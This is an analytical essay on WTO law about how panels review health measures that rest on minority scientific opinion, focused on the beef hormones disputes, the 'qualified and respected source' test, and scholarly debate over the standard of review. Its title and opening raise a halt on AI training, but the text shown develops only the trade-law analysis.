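# Minority scientific opinion in WTO review of precautionary measures, and what it would mean for a halt on AI training

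## What does WTO law ask of a health measure when scientists disagree?

The 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) use it to make trade rules and settle disputes over them. Its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), in force since 1995, covers measures against food-borne, disease and pest risks. A member that bans a food on health grounds must have scientific support for the ban, but the treaty contains no rule on which scientists a government has to follow when they disagree.

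A government may base a health measure on a minority scientific view, meaning one that most of the relevant scientific community does not share, if the view comes from a qualified and respected source. The Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal tribunal, set out this rule in a dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle, in the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (January 1998), usually called *EC – Hormones*. The government that had tried to rely on a minority view still lost. That loss matters as much as the rule to anyone who wants to base a drastic measure on a contested warning, whether the measure is a ban on beef or a halt to the training of AI models. The Appellate Body set out a fuller test in the WTO's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008).

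### The WTO and its tribunals

A WTO dispute begins with consultations between the governments concerned. If those fail, the complaining member asks the Dispute Settlement Body, a meeting of all the members, to set up a panel of three people who hear the evidence and find the facts. Either side may then appeal, but only on questions of law; in principle, the panel decides how much weight the evidence deserves. The Dispute Settlement Body then adopts the ruling, unless every member agrees not to, and asks the losing member to bring its law into line with the treaty.

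The appeal stage no longer works because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, alleging that it overstepped its mandate. The European Union dates the loss of a guaranteed right of appeal to 11 December 2019 (European External Action Service, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, 2026). On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of new members for the hundredth time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026).

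WTO panels still hear cases, and WTO data showed 55 new ones as of October, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). But a government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a tribunal that has no members. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. There have been 25 so far, according to the director of the WTO's legal affairs division, cited in the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In the meantime, 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade have agreed to send their appeals to arbitrators, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*.

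### What the SPS Agreement requires

The SPS Agreement starts from a freedom. In its preamble, reprinted in the FAO's *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements* (the FAO is the United Nations' food agency), the members affirm that each may take the measures it needs to protect human, animal or plant life, so long as it does not use them for arbitrary discrimination or as a disguised trade barrier. Conditions follow in the articles. Seven provisions matter most when scientists disagree:

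- Under Article 2.2, a member may apply a health measure only as far as it needs to for protecting life or health, must rest it on scientific principles, and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence, except as Article 5.7 allows.
- Under Article 3.3, a member may aim for more protection than international standards would give, if it has a scientific justification or has set its level of protection in accordance with Article 5.
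- Under Article 5.1, a member must base its measures on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances".
- Annex A(4) defines that assessment, for food, as an evaluation of the potential for adverse effects on health arising from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or feed.
- Under Article 5.5, a member must avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable differences between the levels of protection it chooses in different situations, if the differences result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.
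- Under Article 5.6, a member may not restrict trade more than it needs to in order to reach its level of protection, taking account of what is technically and economically feasible.
- Under Article 5.7, a member that finds the evidence insufficient for a risk assessment may take a provisional measure on the information it has, while it looks for more.

For food, the international standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which a WTO brochure lists beside sister bodies for plant and animal health.

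The level of protection is the amount of risk a government chooses to tolerate. In *EC – Hormones* the Appellate Body called choosing that level an "autonomous right" and refused to treat it as an exception to a duty to follow international standards. The complaining member therefore has to go first and make a prima facie case, one strong enough to win if the other side does not rebut it. The Appellate Body held that the panel had erred by putting the burden of proof on the government with the ban.

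A member that wants more protection than Codex offers must still produce a risk assessment under Article 5.1. Article 3.3 seems to offer "a scientific justification" as an alternative, and the European side argued that it did. The Appellate Body conceded that the drafting was unclear and that its own reading left little difference between the article's two options. It required the risk assessment anyway, because in its view the assessment maintains the balance between trade and health that the members had negotiated. A government may therefore choose to accept no risk from a substance, but it must use a risk assessment to support its claim that the substance poses one.

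### How closely a panel may look

The SPS Agreement does not set a standard of review, meaning how closely a panel should examine the government's science. The European Communities (EC), as the European Union was then known at the WTO, wanted a lenient standard. It pointed to a clause in the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement that requires a panel to accept a national authority's factual findings if the authority established the facts properly and evaluated them without bias, even if the panel would have reached a different conclusion. The EC also complained that the panel had relied on the majority view among the experts it appointed, when it should only have checked whether the European evidence rested on scientific principles.

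The Appellate Body rejected the borrowed clause because the members had written it into only one treaty, and importing it would shift the balance between the powers they had given to the WTO and those they had kept. It instead found the standard in Article 11 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO's procedural treaty, which directs a panel to make "an objective assessment of the facts of the case".

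In paragraph 117 the Appellate Body used that phrase to rule out both de novo review and total deference. Under de novo review, a panel would decide the question as if the government had never decided it. In this dispute, the three panellists would have formed their own view on whether hormone residues cause cancer. The Appellate Body said earlier panels had "wisely" refused to work that way, because panels are poorly suited to it. Under total deference, a panel would check only whether the authority had followed the right procedure. It could not make an objective assessment of the facts because it would not be assessing them at all.

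That leaves a wide middle ground, and in 1998 the Appellate Body said little about how a panel should work within it. It was clearer that a panel breaches Article 11 only if it deliberately disregards or wilfully distorts the evidence, an error so serious that it "calls into question the good faith of a panel". A mistake in weighing the evidence is not enough. A government whose scientists lose the argument before a panel therefore has little chance of reopening it on appeal.

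### The hormone ban

Farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster and leaner. *EC – Hormones* concerned six of these hormones. Oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally in people and animals, while trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic.

The EC began to restrict the six hormones in 1981 but let member states keep allowing five of them for growth promotion while it studied their effects. It ended that exception in 1988. A 1996 directive, which took effect in July 1997, kept the ban in place. European farmers could not use the hormones for growth, and nobody could sell or import meat from cattle that had received them. Vets could still give animals the natural hormones under strict conditions, for instance to treat fertility problems. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones legally, challenged the ban at the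 WTO in 1996.

The EC stated early on that it was not invoking Article 5.7, the provision for provisional measures. It therefore had to defend the ban as a permanent measure based on a proper risk assessment.

The scientific assessments available to the European Communities did not support its case. The WTO panel report *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997) reviews them. In 1982 a European working group concluded that the three natural hormones would not harm consumers if farmers used them properly, and asked for more data on trenbolone and zeranol. The group kept reviewing those two until 1985, when the European Commission disbanded it just before it was to submit its final report. Some members then published their findings in a veterinary journal in their personal capacity, concluding that residues of both were too low to do harm. In 1988 the joint FAO/WHO expert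 committee on food additives (JECFA) found the natural hormones "unlikely to pose a hazard to human health" when farmers followed good practice, and in its 1988 and 1989 reports it set safe limits for trenbolone and zeranol.

The EC held its own scientific conference in 1995, with the same outcome. Its working group on health risk found that hormone levels in treated meat fell within the range for untreated animals, that people produce far more of these hormones each day than they could eat in meat, and that the body breaks down most of what they swallow. The group cleared every hormone except MGA, on which it had almost no evidence.

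### Paragraph 194

The panel compared the scientific conclusion implicit in the ban, that any residue is unsafe, with the conclusion of the assessments, that residues are safe under good practice. The ban failed because the two did not match. This test leaves hardly any room for dissenting scientists, since a measure built on a minority view will rarely match the conclusion of an official assessment.

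The Appellate Body accepted the comparison as useful but not as the whole test. In paragraph 193 it held that the results of the risk assessment must "sufficiently warrant", or "reasonably support", the measure, so the two must be rationally related. Elsewhere in the WTO appeal report, it loosened the requirement further. A government may rely on an assessment by another member or an international organisation instead of carrying out its own. It need not prove that officials had the assessment in front of them when they made the law. It has to show a potential for harm, meaning that harm is possible, and the panel was wrong to substitute "probability". Assessors may also consider what a laboratory cannot measure, because the relevant risk is the one "in the real world where people live and work and die".

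Under paragraph 194, a risk assessment does not have to reach a "monolithic" conclusion and may set out both mainstream and divergent scientific opinions. Disagreement among qualified scientists who have investigated the particular issue may itself indicate scientific uncertainty. Governments mostly follow mainstream opinion, but other "equally responsible and representative governments may act in good faith" on a divergent opinion "from qualified and respected sources". Doing so does not by itself show that the measure lacks a reasonable relationship to the risk assessment, "especially where the risk involved is life-threatening in character" and appears to be a clear and imminent threat to public health and safety. A tribunal has to decide case by case whether that relationship exists.

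The permission to rely on minority scientific opinion is narrower than its reputation suggests. The Appellate Body said only that relying on a minority view does not by itself invalidate a measure. The government must still show how the minority's findings relate to what the measure does. The paragraph sets a condition on the quality of the source, but no minimum number of dissenting scientists.

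The word "especially" is harder to interpret. It makes the gravity of the risk a consideration rather than a precondition, so a government could in principle rely on dissenters about a minor ailment. But the Appellate Body did not explain what gravity adds. It might lower the amount of evidence a government needs, or it might only mean that the tribunal should assess the existing evidence more leniently. Paragraph 124 suggests the second reading. There the Appellate Body said that a panel deciding whether the evidence suffices should bear in mind that responsible governments act with prudence where a risk is irreversible, such as "life-terminating" damage to health. The Appellate Body also never addressed whether a harm that would take years to appear, like any cancer from hormone residues, counts as "imminent".

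The EC also argued that the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law and applied to risk assessment as well as risk management. The principle is, roughly, that governments need not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against serious harm. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" and not a principle of law. Canada considered it an emerging principle that might one day become law. The Appellate Body declined to settle that "important, but abstract" question. It found precaution reflected in Article 5.7, Article 3.3 and the preamble, but held that the principle does not override Article 5.1 or excuse a measure that breaks the treaty. Paragraph 194 therefore mattered more to the EC, because it offered the main argument left to a government acting against mainstream scientific opinion.

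### Why the minority view failed anyway

The EC's best evidence came from Dr Lucier, one of the panel's own advisers. He told the joint meeting of experts in February 1997 that, of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. He linked perhaps several thousand of those cases to oestrogens from all sources outside the body, including eggs, meat, plants and fungi. He estimated that one of the 110,000 cases would come from eating meat from cattle given oestrogens for growth, even if farmers used them as prescribed.

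The panel had dealt with this in a footnote. There it described the figure as a statistical range of 0 to 1 in a million, "not a scientifically identified risk", and attributed the risk to all the oestrogen in treated meat, most of which would be there without any treatment. The Appellate Body agreed that the panel had misread him: Lucier had meant only the small fraction added for growth. It let the error stand, since it saw neither deliberate disregard of the evidence nor negligence gross enough to amount to bad faith. It even worked out in a footnote of its own what the estimate would mean for Europe. The EU had 371 million inhabitants in 1995, so up to 371 people would get cancer. (The calculation includes men, although the passage it relies on is about women.)

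The Appellate Body objected in paragraph 198 that Lucier's opinion did not purport to result from studies, by him or under his supervision, that focused specifically on hormone residues in meat from treated cattle. The EC itself had cited studies of that kind to the panel, and they had found the hormones safe. The Appellate Body therefore held that his "single divergent opinion" was "not reasonably sufficient to overturn" their conclusions. It did not question his qualifications or object that the risk he estimated was too small. It had already held in paragraph 186 that the treaty sets no minimum magnitude of risk, so a government may ban a substance over one case in a million.

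Under paragraph 194, a government may rely on dissenting scientists, but the word "overturn" four paragraphs later seems to conflict with that permission. If a dissenting view must defeat the majority's studies before a government may use it, very little of the permission remains, because a view that defeats those studies will soon become the majority view. The Appellate Body may have meant only that an opinion without a study behind it cannot outweigh several studies of the exact question, and that a dissenting study of residues in meat would have fared differently. Paragraph 194 supports this more charitable reading, since its remark on scientific uncertainty concerns scientists "who have investigated the particular issue at hand". The Appellate Body did not have to say which reading was right, because no such dissenting study was before it.

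Lucier's support for the EC was also limited. He told the panel that he knew of no scientific evidence that any of the six hormones had unequivocally harmed people when farmers used them properly, though some information raised concern about a slight effect. The EC had relied heavily on a newer hypothesis that oestrogen damages DNA directly, but Lucier thought this made no difference to the risk from eating treated meat.

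#### General studies and specific risks

The EC cited studies linking the hormones to cancer, but they did not assess the risk from hormone residues in meat from treated cattle. In 1987 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) published monographs that classed oestrogens as carcinogenic, androgens such as testosterone as probably carcinogenic, and progestins such as progesterone as possibly carcinogenic. The EC also submitted articles and opinions from individual scientists. One was Dr Liehr, a member of its delegation, who had tested oestrogens at high doses and argued that they could damage genes. When asked about low doses, he told the panel that there were no data and that he had never called his idea more than a hypothesis.

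In paragraph 200 the Appellate Body accepted that this material showed "the existence of a general risk of cancer". It found the studies "relevant" but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand", because none of them evaluated the risk from residues in the meat of cattle given the hormones for growth. The requirement of specificity comes from Annex A(4), which defines a food risk assessment by the harm that arises from a substance's presence in food. A finding that oestrogen causes cancer does not show what dose is harmful, and the dispute was about dose, since everyone's body makes oestrogen and treated meat adds very little. The panel also observed that JECFA had taken the IARC monographs into account and still found the residues safe.

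The same requirement had a harsher effect in the case of MGA, where the EC's only evidence was IARC's findings on progestins, the class of hormones whose action MGA imitates. The Appellate Body wanted studies of how closely MGA resembles other progestins and of how its residues affect people who eat them. It found neither, and upheld the panel's conclusion that no risk assessment existed. But the United States and Canada had told the panel that they had assessments of MGA and had declined to hand them over, saying the material was proprietary and confidential. The EC objected that the panel should not have allowed this. It is uncomfortable that a government can lose for lack of specific studies while its opponents withhold theirs. Article 5.7 exists for governments that lack the evidence for an assessment, but the EC had chosen not to rely on it.

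#### Ascertainable risk and theoretical uncertainty

The EC also drew on scientists who stressed how uncertain and changeable scientific knowledge is. Science can never prove that a substance will never harm anyone, so some "theoretical uncertainty" always remains, but in paragraph 186 the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this is not the kind of risk that a government assesses under Article 5.1. The same doubt applies to every substance, so if it counted, it would justify banning any of them, and the duty to assess risks would have no content. A risk has to be ascertainable, meaning that someone can show it exists. Otherwise, "how does a Member ever know or demonstrate that it exists"?

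In places, the panel had gone further and seemed to require a risk of a certain size before a government could act, which the Appellate Body rejected. The test is therefore whether someone has established the risk, whatever its size. A government may act on a one-in-a-million chance of cancer from a known exposure if someone has done the work to establish it, but not on a possible catastrophe merely because nobody can rule it out. Lucier's estimate sits awkwardly between these cases. It was more than theoretical doubt because it gave a mechanism and a number for this particular exposure, but its range started at zero and no study of the exposure supported it.

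#### The assessment nobody made

The risk of misuse might have saved the ban. Nearly all the reassuring studies assumed that farmers followed good veterinary practice. If farmers did not, the Appellate Body reasoned, the hormones "may or may not be" safe. The panel had rejected the EC's arguments about misuse, mainly because it regarded control problems as a matter for risk management, not scientific assessment. It added that, in any case, the EC had given no convincing evidence that abuse of these hormones was harder to control than abuse of other veterinary drugs. The Appellate Body called it a fundamental legal error to exclude such risks in advance. A risk assessment can include risks from abuse and from the difficulty of detecting it at the border.

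But the EC had not assessed them. It had only pointed out that the studies assumed good practice. A European Parliament committee had looked into the problem in the late 1980s, but the EC gave the panel none of the studies or evidence the committee had seen. One paper from the 1995 conference set out a theoretical framework for analysing abuse and control together, but did not investigate what happened on American farms or at European ports. The Appellate Body considered it "the beginning of an assessment" at best.

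The Appellate Body concluded in paragraph 208 that the EC had provided no risk assessment that reasonably supported the ban. This meant the ban violated Article 5.1 and, as a result, Article 3.3. The Dispute Settlement Body adopted the ruling on 13 February 1998, according to the WTO's summary of *EC – Hormones*.

The Appellate Body did clear the EC of protectionism. The panel had found a breach of Article 5.5 because the EC banned the hormones but allowed carbadox, a feed additive for piglets that is known to cause cancer. The Appellate Body agreed that the EC had no good justification for the difference, but reversed the finding because it saw no proof that the difference resulted in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The ban applied equally to European and American farmers, and there was evidence of real public anxiety about hormones and of a black market in veterinary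 drugs. The Appellate Body accepted that the EC had acted out of concern for health, and ruled against the ban because it lacked a supporting risk assessment.

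## Can judges tell a respected minority from a fringe, and should they defer to it?

Under the four-step test of 2008, a panel reviewing a health measure based on a minority view must verify that the view comes from a "qualified and respected source". The Appellate Body had used that phrase in *EC – Hormones* without explaining it. Du (2010), in *Standard of Review under the SPS Agreement after EC Hormones II*, sets out the later explanation that the view needs enough scientific and methodological rigour to count as reputable science by the standards of the relevant scientific community. A panel therefore has to check the person or institution the view comes from, the rigour of the work, and whether it meets the standards of other scientists in the field. A view can pass one of these checks and fail another.

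### Credentials, rigour and recognition

Credentials are easier to check than rigour or recognition, since a panellist can read a list of posts and publications without knowing any toxicology. To judge rigour, someone has to read the study and check whether the researchers used a control group, measured the right exposure and reported unfavourable results. Recognition depends on what specialists think of the work, including those who disagree with its conclusion.

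Suppose a virologist with a Nobel Prize announces that a fungicide on imported grapes damages children's nerves, and her government bans the grapes. She has read some case reports but has done no experiments and has never worked in toxicology. The ban should fail on rigour because she has produced no work that anyone could examine, even though it would pass if credentials were enough. Dr Lucier's cancer estimate failed in 1998 for much the same reason, since he had not studied residues in treated meat.

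Suppose that two unknown vets with ordinary credentials run a rigorous feeding trial of the same fungicide at a provincial laboratory. They use doses that match what children eat, and the colleague who examines the animals does not know which ones received it. They find nerve damage and publish in a minor journal. Their work lacks recognition only because toxicologists have not read it. If "respected" means having a reputation, a government is not allowed to rely on what could be the best evidence available. It makes more sense to apply the word to the work. The 2008 wording allows this, because a panel's experts can apply their field's standards to a paper they have never seen. On that reading, though, "respected" adds little to "rigorous".

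Judges have a harder task when a field is divided. Suppose laboratory toxicologists trust only animal experiments with measured doses. They dismiss surveys of exposed families because other differences between the families could explain any illness. Epidemiologists trust the surveys and consider experiments on rats given high doses irrelevant to children eating grapes. Both schools have professors, journals and standards that their members meet. The epidemiologists find harm, and the government bans the grapes. The ban rests on legitimate science if the relevant community consists of epidemiologists, but not if it consists of toxicologists. If the community includes both, it has no common standards to apply. The panel would therefore decide whether the science was legitimate by choosing the community, before anyone looked at the evidence.

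A panel cannot tell a respected minority from a fringe just by asking whether a view meets the standards of its own school. Homeopaths have training colleges and journals too, and a homeopathic paper may satisfy all of their standards. The panel would need a reason from outside the school to trust it, for instance that its methods have produced predictions that could have failed but did not, or that neighbouring fields rely on its results. A judge can understand such reasons, but weighing them is still a scientific judgement, which panels are supposed to leave to governments as far as they can.

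### The circularity objection

If the scientific community's standards define legitimate science, and the majority sets those standards, the majority decides which minority views a government may follow. Allowing governments to rely on dissent then looks circular. The rule would protect mild disagreement but exclude anyone whose theory threatens the majority's methods, even though such a dissenter, if right, would have the most to teach a regulator.

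Scientists can judge a piece of work competent without believing its conclusion. A referee, for example, may recommend publishing a paper whose result she doubts. The Appellate Body relied on this distinction in 2008, when it held that the wider scientific community must regard a minority view as legitimate science but need not accept it as correct. According to Du, the ruling also means that panels should ask their experts whether the evidence the government relied on can support its conclusions, even if the experts hold a different view.

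The second hormones dispute shows that experts can answer such a question. Dr Guttenplan, one of the panel's advisers, said that the European Communities (EC) had done "a thorough job" of identifying the potential harm from oestradiol-17β in treated meat. He also thought that an experiment measuring the effect of treated beef on oestrogen levels in children's blood would be important in establishing or refuting the EC's case. He could therefore approve of the assessment without deciding whether its conclusion was true.

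This reply works as long as the two sides share their methods. It fails for the toxicologists and the epidemiologists, because each group thinks the other's work is incompetent. Experts asked whether the other side is competent will then give the same answer as if they were asked whether it is right, so the majority can again veto the minority. A panel can therefore recognise a respectable minority fairly well when experts disagree about what the data mean, but poorly when they disagree about what counts as data.

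In a footnote to *Food Fears*, Guzman (2005) makes the related objection that deciding whether a source is qualified and respected already involves evaluating science, so the condition cannot be a neutral first step. His example is the Appellate Body's dismissal of Lucier, which, right or wrong, was an evaluation of scientific evidence. That is true, but some evaluations need much less expertise than others. A lawyer can find out whether a scientist has studied residues in meat by reading his publications, while working out whether the residues cause cancer requires laboratory research.

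In practice, the experts a panel appoints stand in for the scientific community. Under Article 11.2 of the SPS Agreement, the panel should choose them in consultation with the parties. In a divided field, this choice may be the most important stage of the case, since five toxicologists would give the opposite advice about the grapes from five epidemiologists. A government that relies on a minority view therefore has good reason to argue hard over who is appointed.

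### General acceptance or reliability

American judges face a similar problem when they decide which experts a jury may hear, and they have developed two tests. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected evidence from an early lie detector based on blood pressure. It held that a technique must first have gained general acceptance in its field. A judge can apply this test without much scientific skill, by asking specialists what they accept, but it excludes good new techniques until specialists accept them.

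The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Under *Daubert*, the judge decides whether the expert's reasoning is reliable. The judge may ask whether the theory is testable and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique gives wrong results and what standards control its use. General acceptance still counts, but a judge can admit expert testimony without it. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that judges would have to become "amateur scientists".

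*Frye* excludes minority methods, but an expert who applies an accepted technique and reaches an unpopular conclusion can still testify. The Appellate Body's 2008 test also allows unpopular conclusions. It resembles *Daubert* in its focus on rigour, and *Frye* in its use of the scientific community's standards to measure that rigour. The table applies all three tests to the constructed cases.

| | *Frye* | *Daubert* | Appellate Body, 2008 |
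| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobel virologist with no study | Fails: she has used no accepted method | Fails: she offers nothing that a judge could test | Fails on rigour, despite her reputation |
| Careful trial by unknown vets | Passes if feeding trials are a standard method | Passes | Passes if "respected" describes the work |
| Epidemiologists in a divided field | Probably fails: half the field rejects their method | Depends on the judge's own assessment | Depends on whom the panel counts as the community |

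A mistake at this stage matters more at the WTO than in an American trial, where a jury that hears a doubtful expert also hears the other side's expert and may believe that one instead. A WTO panel has no jury, and once it accepts a view as reputable science, it cannot ask whether the view is right. It can ask only whether the government reasoned coherently from that view and whether the results sufficiently warrant the measure. This favors a strict threshold, but if the panel wrongly rejects the view, it rules against a government for protecting its people from a real danger.

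### The case for leaving the science alone

Guzman would remove the threshold. In his 2005 article, he proposes that panels accept a government's reading of the science, its tolerance of risk and the link it draws between the two. The government would still be legally required to base its measure on a risk assessment, but panels would not review its content.

He first compares health measures with ordinary trade restrictions such as safeguards, which are temporary barriers that protect an industry from a surge of imports. Review has the same benefits in both cases, because removing a ban helps trade equally whether the government called it a safeguard or a health measure. But in his view, review does more harm when it concerns health measures, because panels make more mistakes about them. Countries differ in how much risk they accept and how far they trust a piece of evidence, and a panel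 has no good way to find out what a population wants. Its members usually have no scientific training, are supposed to finish within about six months, and have no research budget.

The mistakes also do more damage. Guzman rejects the common fear that the WTO will force dangerous food on people, because a government that cares enough will refuse to comply. The EC kept its hormone ban after losing in 1998, and the WTO then authorised the United States to impose trade sanctions of up to $117 million a year, and Canada up to $11.3 million. The sanctions added a second trade barrier to the ban, and the EC's refusal to comply showed that the WTO could not enforce its ruling. Guzman thinks everyone would have been better off without the ruling.

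He thinks a panel must either respect a government's view of the science or form its own. The panel should therefore concentrate on what it can judge well: whether the government published its rules and answered questions about its risk assessment, whether it discriminated, and whether a less restrictive measure would have given the same protection. A government that loses on one of these points can usually fix the problem and keep its protection. Australia lost a dispute in 1998 because it restricted Canadian salmon but admitted comparable fish. It then restricted the other fish too and kept the salmon restrictions in modified form.

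Guzman admits that the salmon dispute also shows a difficulty. To decide whether herring and salmon were comparable, the panel had to compare the disease risks they carried, so it was evaluating science again, under the heading of discrimination. Guzman answers that many cases will not raise this problem, and that a proposal can be worth adopting even if it only reduces the number of errors.

A stronger reply to his claim about benefits is that review also affects which barriers governments choose. He compares only the gain from removing one barrier of each kind. If panels examined safeguards closely but never looked at the science behind health bans, an industry that wanted protection would ask for a health ban. The benefit of reviewing health measures therefore includes discouraging bans that governments expect panels to reject.

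Guzman relies on publicity to prevent this. The less plausible the health argument, the more other countries and domestic consumers will protest. As evidence he points to the national security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's agreement on trade in goods. In 2005 most lawyers believed that no panel could review a government's use of the exception, yet governments rarely invoked it. That evidence is weaker now. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium on national security grounds and defended them at the WTO under the exception. A year later the panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* held that panels can review its use. Governments held back for decades, but their restraint depended on caring what others thought of them.

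Guzman (2009), in *Determining the Appropriate Standard of Review in WTO Disputes*, also proposes a middle course between full review and none. A tribunal is neutral but poorly informed, while a government is well informed but may be biased, so he argues that the standard should depend on which weakness matters more for the question at hand. A panel can decide for itself whether a study exists and contains what the government claims. It should also look closely at whether the government considered all the relevant evidence, because omitting inconvenient facts can easily make a bad decision look good. When the evidence conflicts, Guzman asks whether a government must adopt the majority view or only a credible one, and he favours deferring to the government.

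Under this approach, a panel would strictly check the credentials and publications of the "qualified and respected source" and look hard for studies the government had ignored, but it would not review anything else. That is a workable middle position, although Guzman repeats in the same article that there is little middle ground.

### What the scientific requirement is for

How strict a panel should be depends on why the treaty requires science at all. Peel (2012), in *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)*, argues that the case law has never given a strong reason of principle for its standard of review, which is how closely panels examine a measure. In 1998 the Appellate Body relied on the treaty's wording and on the limits of what panels can do, but a panel can't work out from either how much weight a dissenting scientist deserves.

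Peel draws on social science research into the limits of risk assessment and proposes that how closely a panel reviews a measure should depend on the kind of risk. Salmonella in chicken is a familiar hazard with decades of data, so a panel could reasonably expect a government to explain why it rejects the standard findings. With a new technology, scientists may not agree on which harms to look for, and demanding the usual assessment would favour whoever says nothing has gone wrong yet.

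A panel would have difficulty classifying the risk, because governments with weak cases will say that their field is deeply uncertain and exporters will say that the science is settled. It would have to resolve the scientific dispute to decide how closely to examine it. In Peel's favour, the standard already varies. Article 5.1 requires an assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances", and in 2008 the Appellate Body relied on those words to excuse the EC from separating the effect of hormone residues from that of other sources of oestrogen. If panels adjust their demands to the risk anyway, it would be better for them to explain how.

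In *Continued suspense*, Hoekman and Trachtman (2010) offer the kind of rationale that Peel finds missing. They read the scientific requirement as a way to detect protectionism. Tribunals cannot observe legislators' motives directly, so they look for objective signs of a measure's purpose. A measure with some scientific basis probably addresses a real danger to consumers, while one without it more likely exists to keep out foreign competitors. On this reading, a panel needs only enough science to make the health motive believable, and need not know whether that science is right. A serious minority view can therefore be sufficient.

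Hoekman and Trachtman add that foreigners have no voice in the politics of the importing country. A ban may cost foreign farmers a great deal and domestic voters very little, and the legislature will consider only the cost to voters. *Administrative Law Tools and the "Mood" of the Appellate Body decision*, a November 2008 blog post, likewise argues that courts and voters hold a national regulator to account at home, but no election makes it answer to people abroad. The duty to produce a risk assessment partly fills this gap by making the government give public reasons that outsiders can examine.

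These two versions of the argument have different consequences for a minority view. If the aim is to expose hidden motives, a government should win when it honestly believes a handful of dissenters. If the aim is to protect outsiders who cannot vote, honest belief is not enough, because Canadian ranchers lose the same income whether or not European officials are sincere. They can fairly ask for reasons that a competent scientist would take seriously. The condition of a "qualified and respected source" fits this second aim better, since it concerns the quality of the reasons, not the government's honesty.

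The case law supports that reading too. The trade lawyer Robert Hudec, whom Hoekman and Trachtman quote at length, argued that the SPS Agreement forbids unjustified regulation, not just discrimination. On his reading, a food measure without a scientific basis breaks the treaty even if it treats foreign and domestic goods alike. Hoekman and Trachtman reply that nobody has brought such a case against a measure that affects both equally, and that sanctions cannot exceed the harm to trade anyway. But *EC – Hormones* is hard to reconcile with their theory that the scientific requirement is a test for protectionism, because the tribunal found that a government had violated the requirement just after clearing it of protectionism. They present their theory as only one possible way to understand the rule.

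### How much the 2008 ruling changed

Du wants panels to review the science, but with more respect for the government's own approach. He argues that before 2008 they had come close to de novo review while denying it. In a dispute over Japanese testing rules for fruit varieties, the panel went straight to its own experts' opinions and hardly discussed Japan's reasoning. When Japan later defended its restrictions on American apples, it asked for some discretion in weighing the evidence on fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, but the Appellate Body refused. Du objects that the panels looked for the correct science when they should have asked whether Japan's reading of it was reasonable, though he does not claim that Japan should have won either case.

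Du finds it odd that panels defer to national authorities over dumping, where only money is at stake, but not over health. Claus-Dieter Ehlermann, a former member of the Appellate Body, attributes the difference to procedure. The Anti-Dumping Agreement tells a national authority how to investigate, whom to hear and what to publish, so a panel has a proper record to defer to. The SPS Agreement has no such rules and does not even require a government to do its own assessment. Du asks what would happen if a government voluntarily followed procedures as careful as those in the Anti-Dumping Agreement. Ehlermann and his co-author admitted that the answer was unclear. It seems sensible to give such a government more deference, since hearings and published reasons make it harder to pass off a fringe opinion as a serious one.

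According to Du, the 2008 ruling reversed the trend. A panel must now begin with the government's risk assessment and may not simply follow the majority of its experts. If it sets aside testimony that supports the government, as the panel in the second hormones dispute had done with Guttenplan's, it must explain why. This last duty may be the most useful to a minority, because the panel must answer the dissenters even if it does not believe them.

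It is less certain that the ruling made panels more lenient. A panel that reads the government's report first can still read it as critically as before, and words such as "coherent" and "reputable" leave room for the old scrutiny. The 2008 blog post describes the change as one of "mood", which Justice Frankfurter of the US Supreme Court used in a 1951 opinion to mean an attitude that guides judgement without fixed rules, and which is therefore hard to enforce on appeal. Du himself doubted that the new approach would spread beyond disputes about human health, and in 2010 Australia lost under the new test over its restrictions on New Zealand apples.

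### The willing expert

Exporters such as the United States and Canada, which disputed the validity of the new European evidence on hormones, have reason to dislike a lenient test. A government that wants to protect its farmers can probably find a qualified scientist to support a ban.

Simple arithmetic shows why this worry is serious. Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists, and one in a hundred will wrongly believe that a harmless substance is dangerous. A government looking for support can expect to find ten qualified specialists who hold that view. The existence of a qualified dissenter is therefore almost no evidence that the danger is real. Demanding a proper study reduces the problem but does not remove it. If researchers run 20 sound studies of a harmless substance, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing harm by accident, the chance that at least one will show harm is about 64 per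 cent. The government can then cite a properly conducted study in its support.

The best protection against this is for the panel to look at the studies that the government left out. A panel that sees all 20 will recognise the outlier, and it can ask why the government's assessment did not discuss the other 19. Guzman would let a panel examine this kind of question closely, because selective use of evidence is a sign of bias that a neutral outsider can spot. A government may still prefer the one study, for instance because only that study tested children, but it has to give its reason.

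An American appeals court tried another safeguard in 1995, when *Daubert* was sent back to it. The judges asked whether the experts had done their research independently or for the lawsuit. That question would have been awkward for the EC, which commissioned 17 studies after its defeat in 1998 and then relied on them to keep its ban. But the EC could hardly have met the Appellate Body's demand for specific studies without paying someone to do them, and regulators and manufacturers fund much of the research on product safety. Judges have reason to read a commissioned study more carefully, but its funding is a poor reason to reject it unread.

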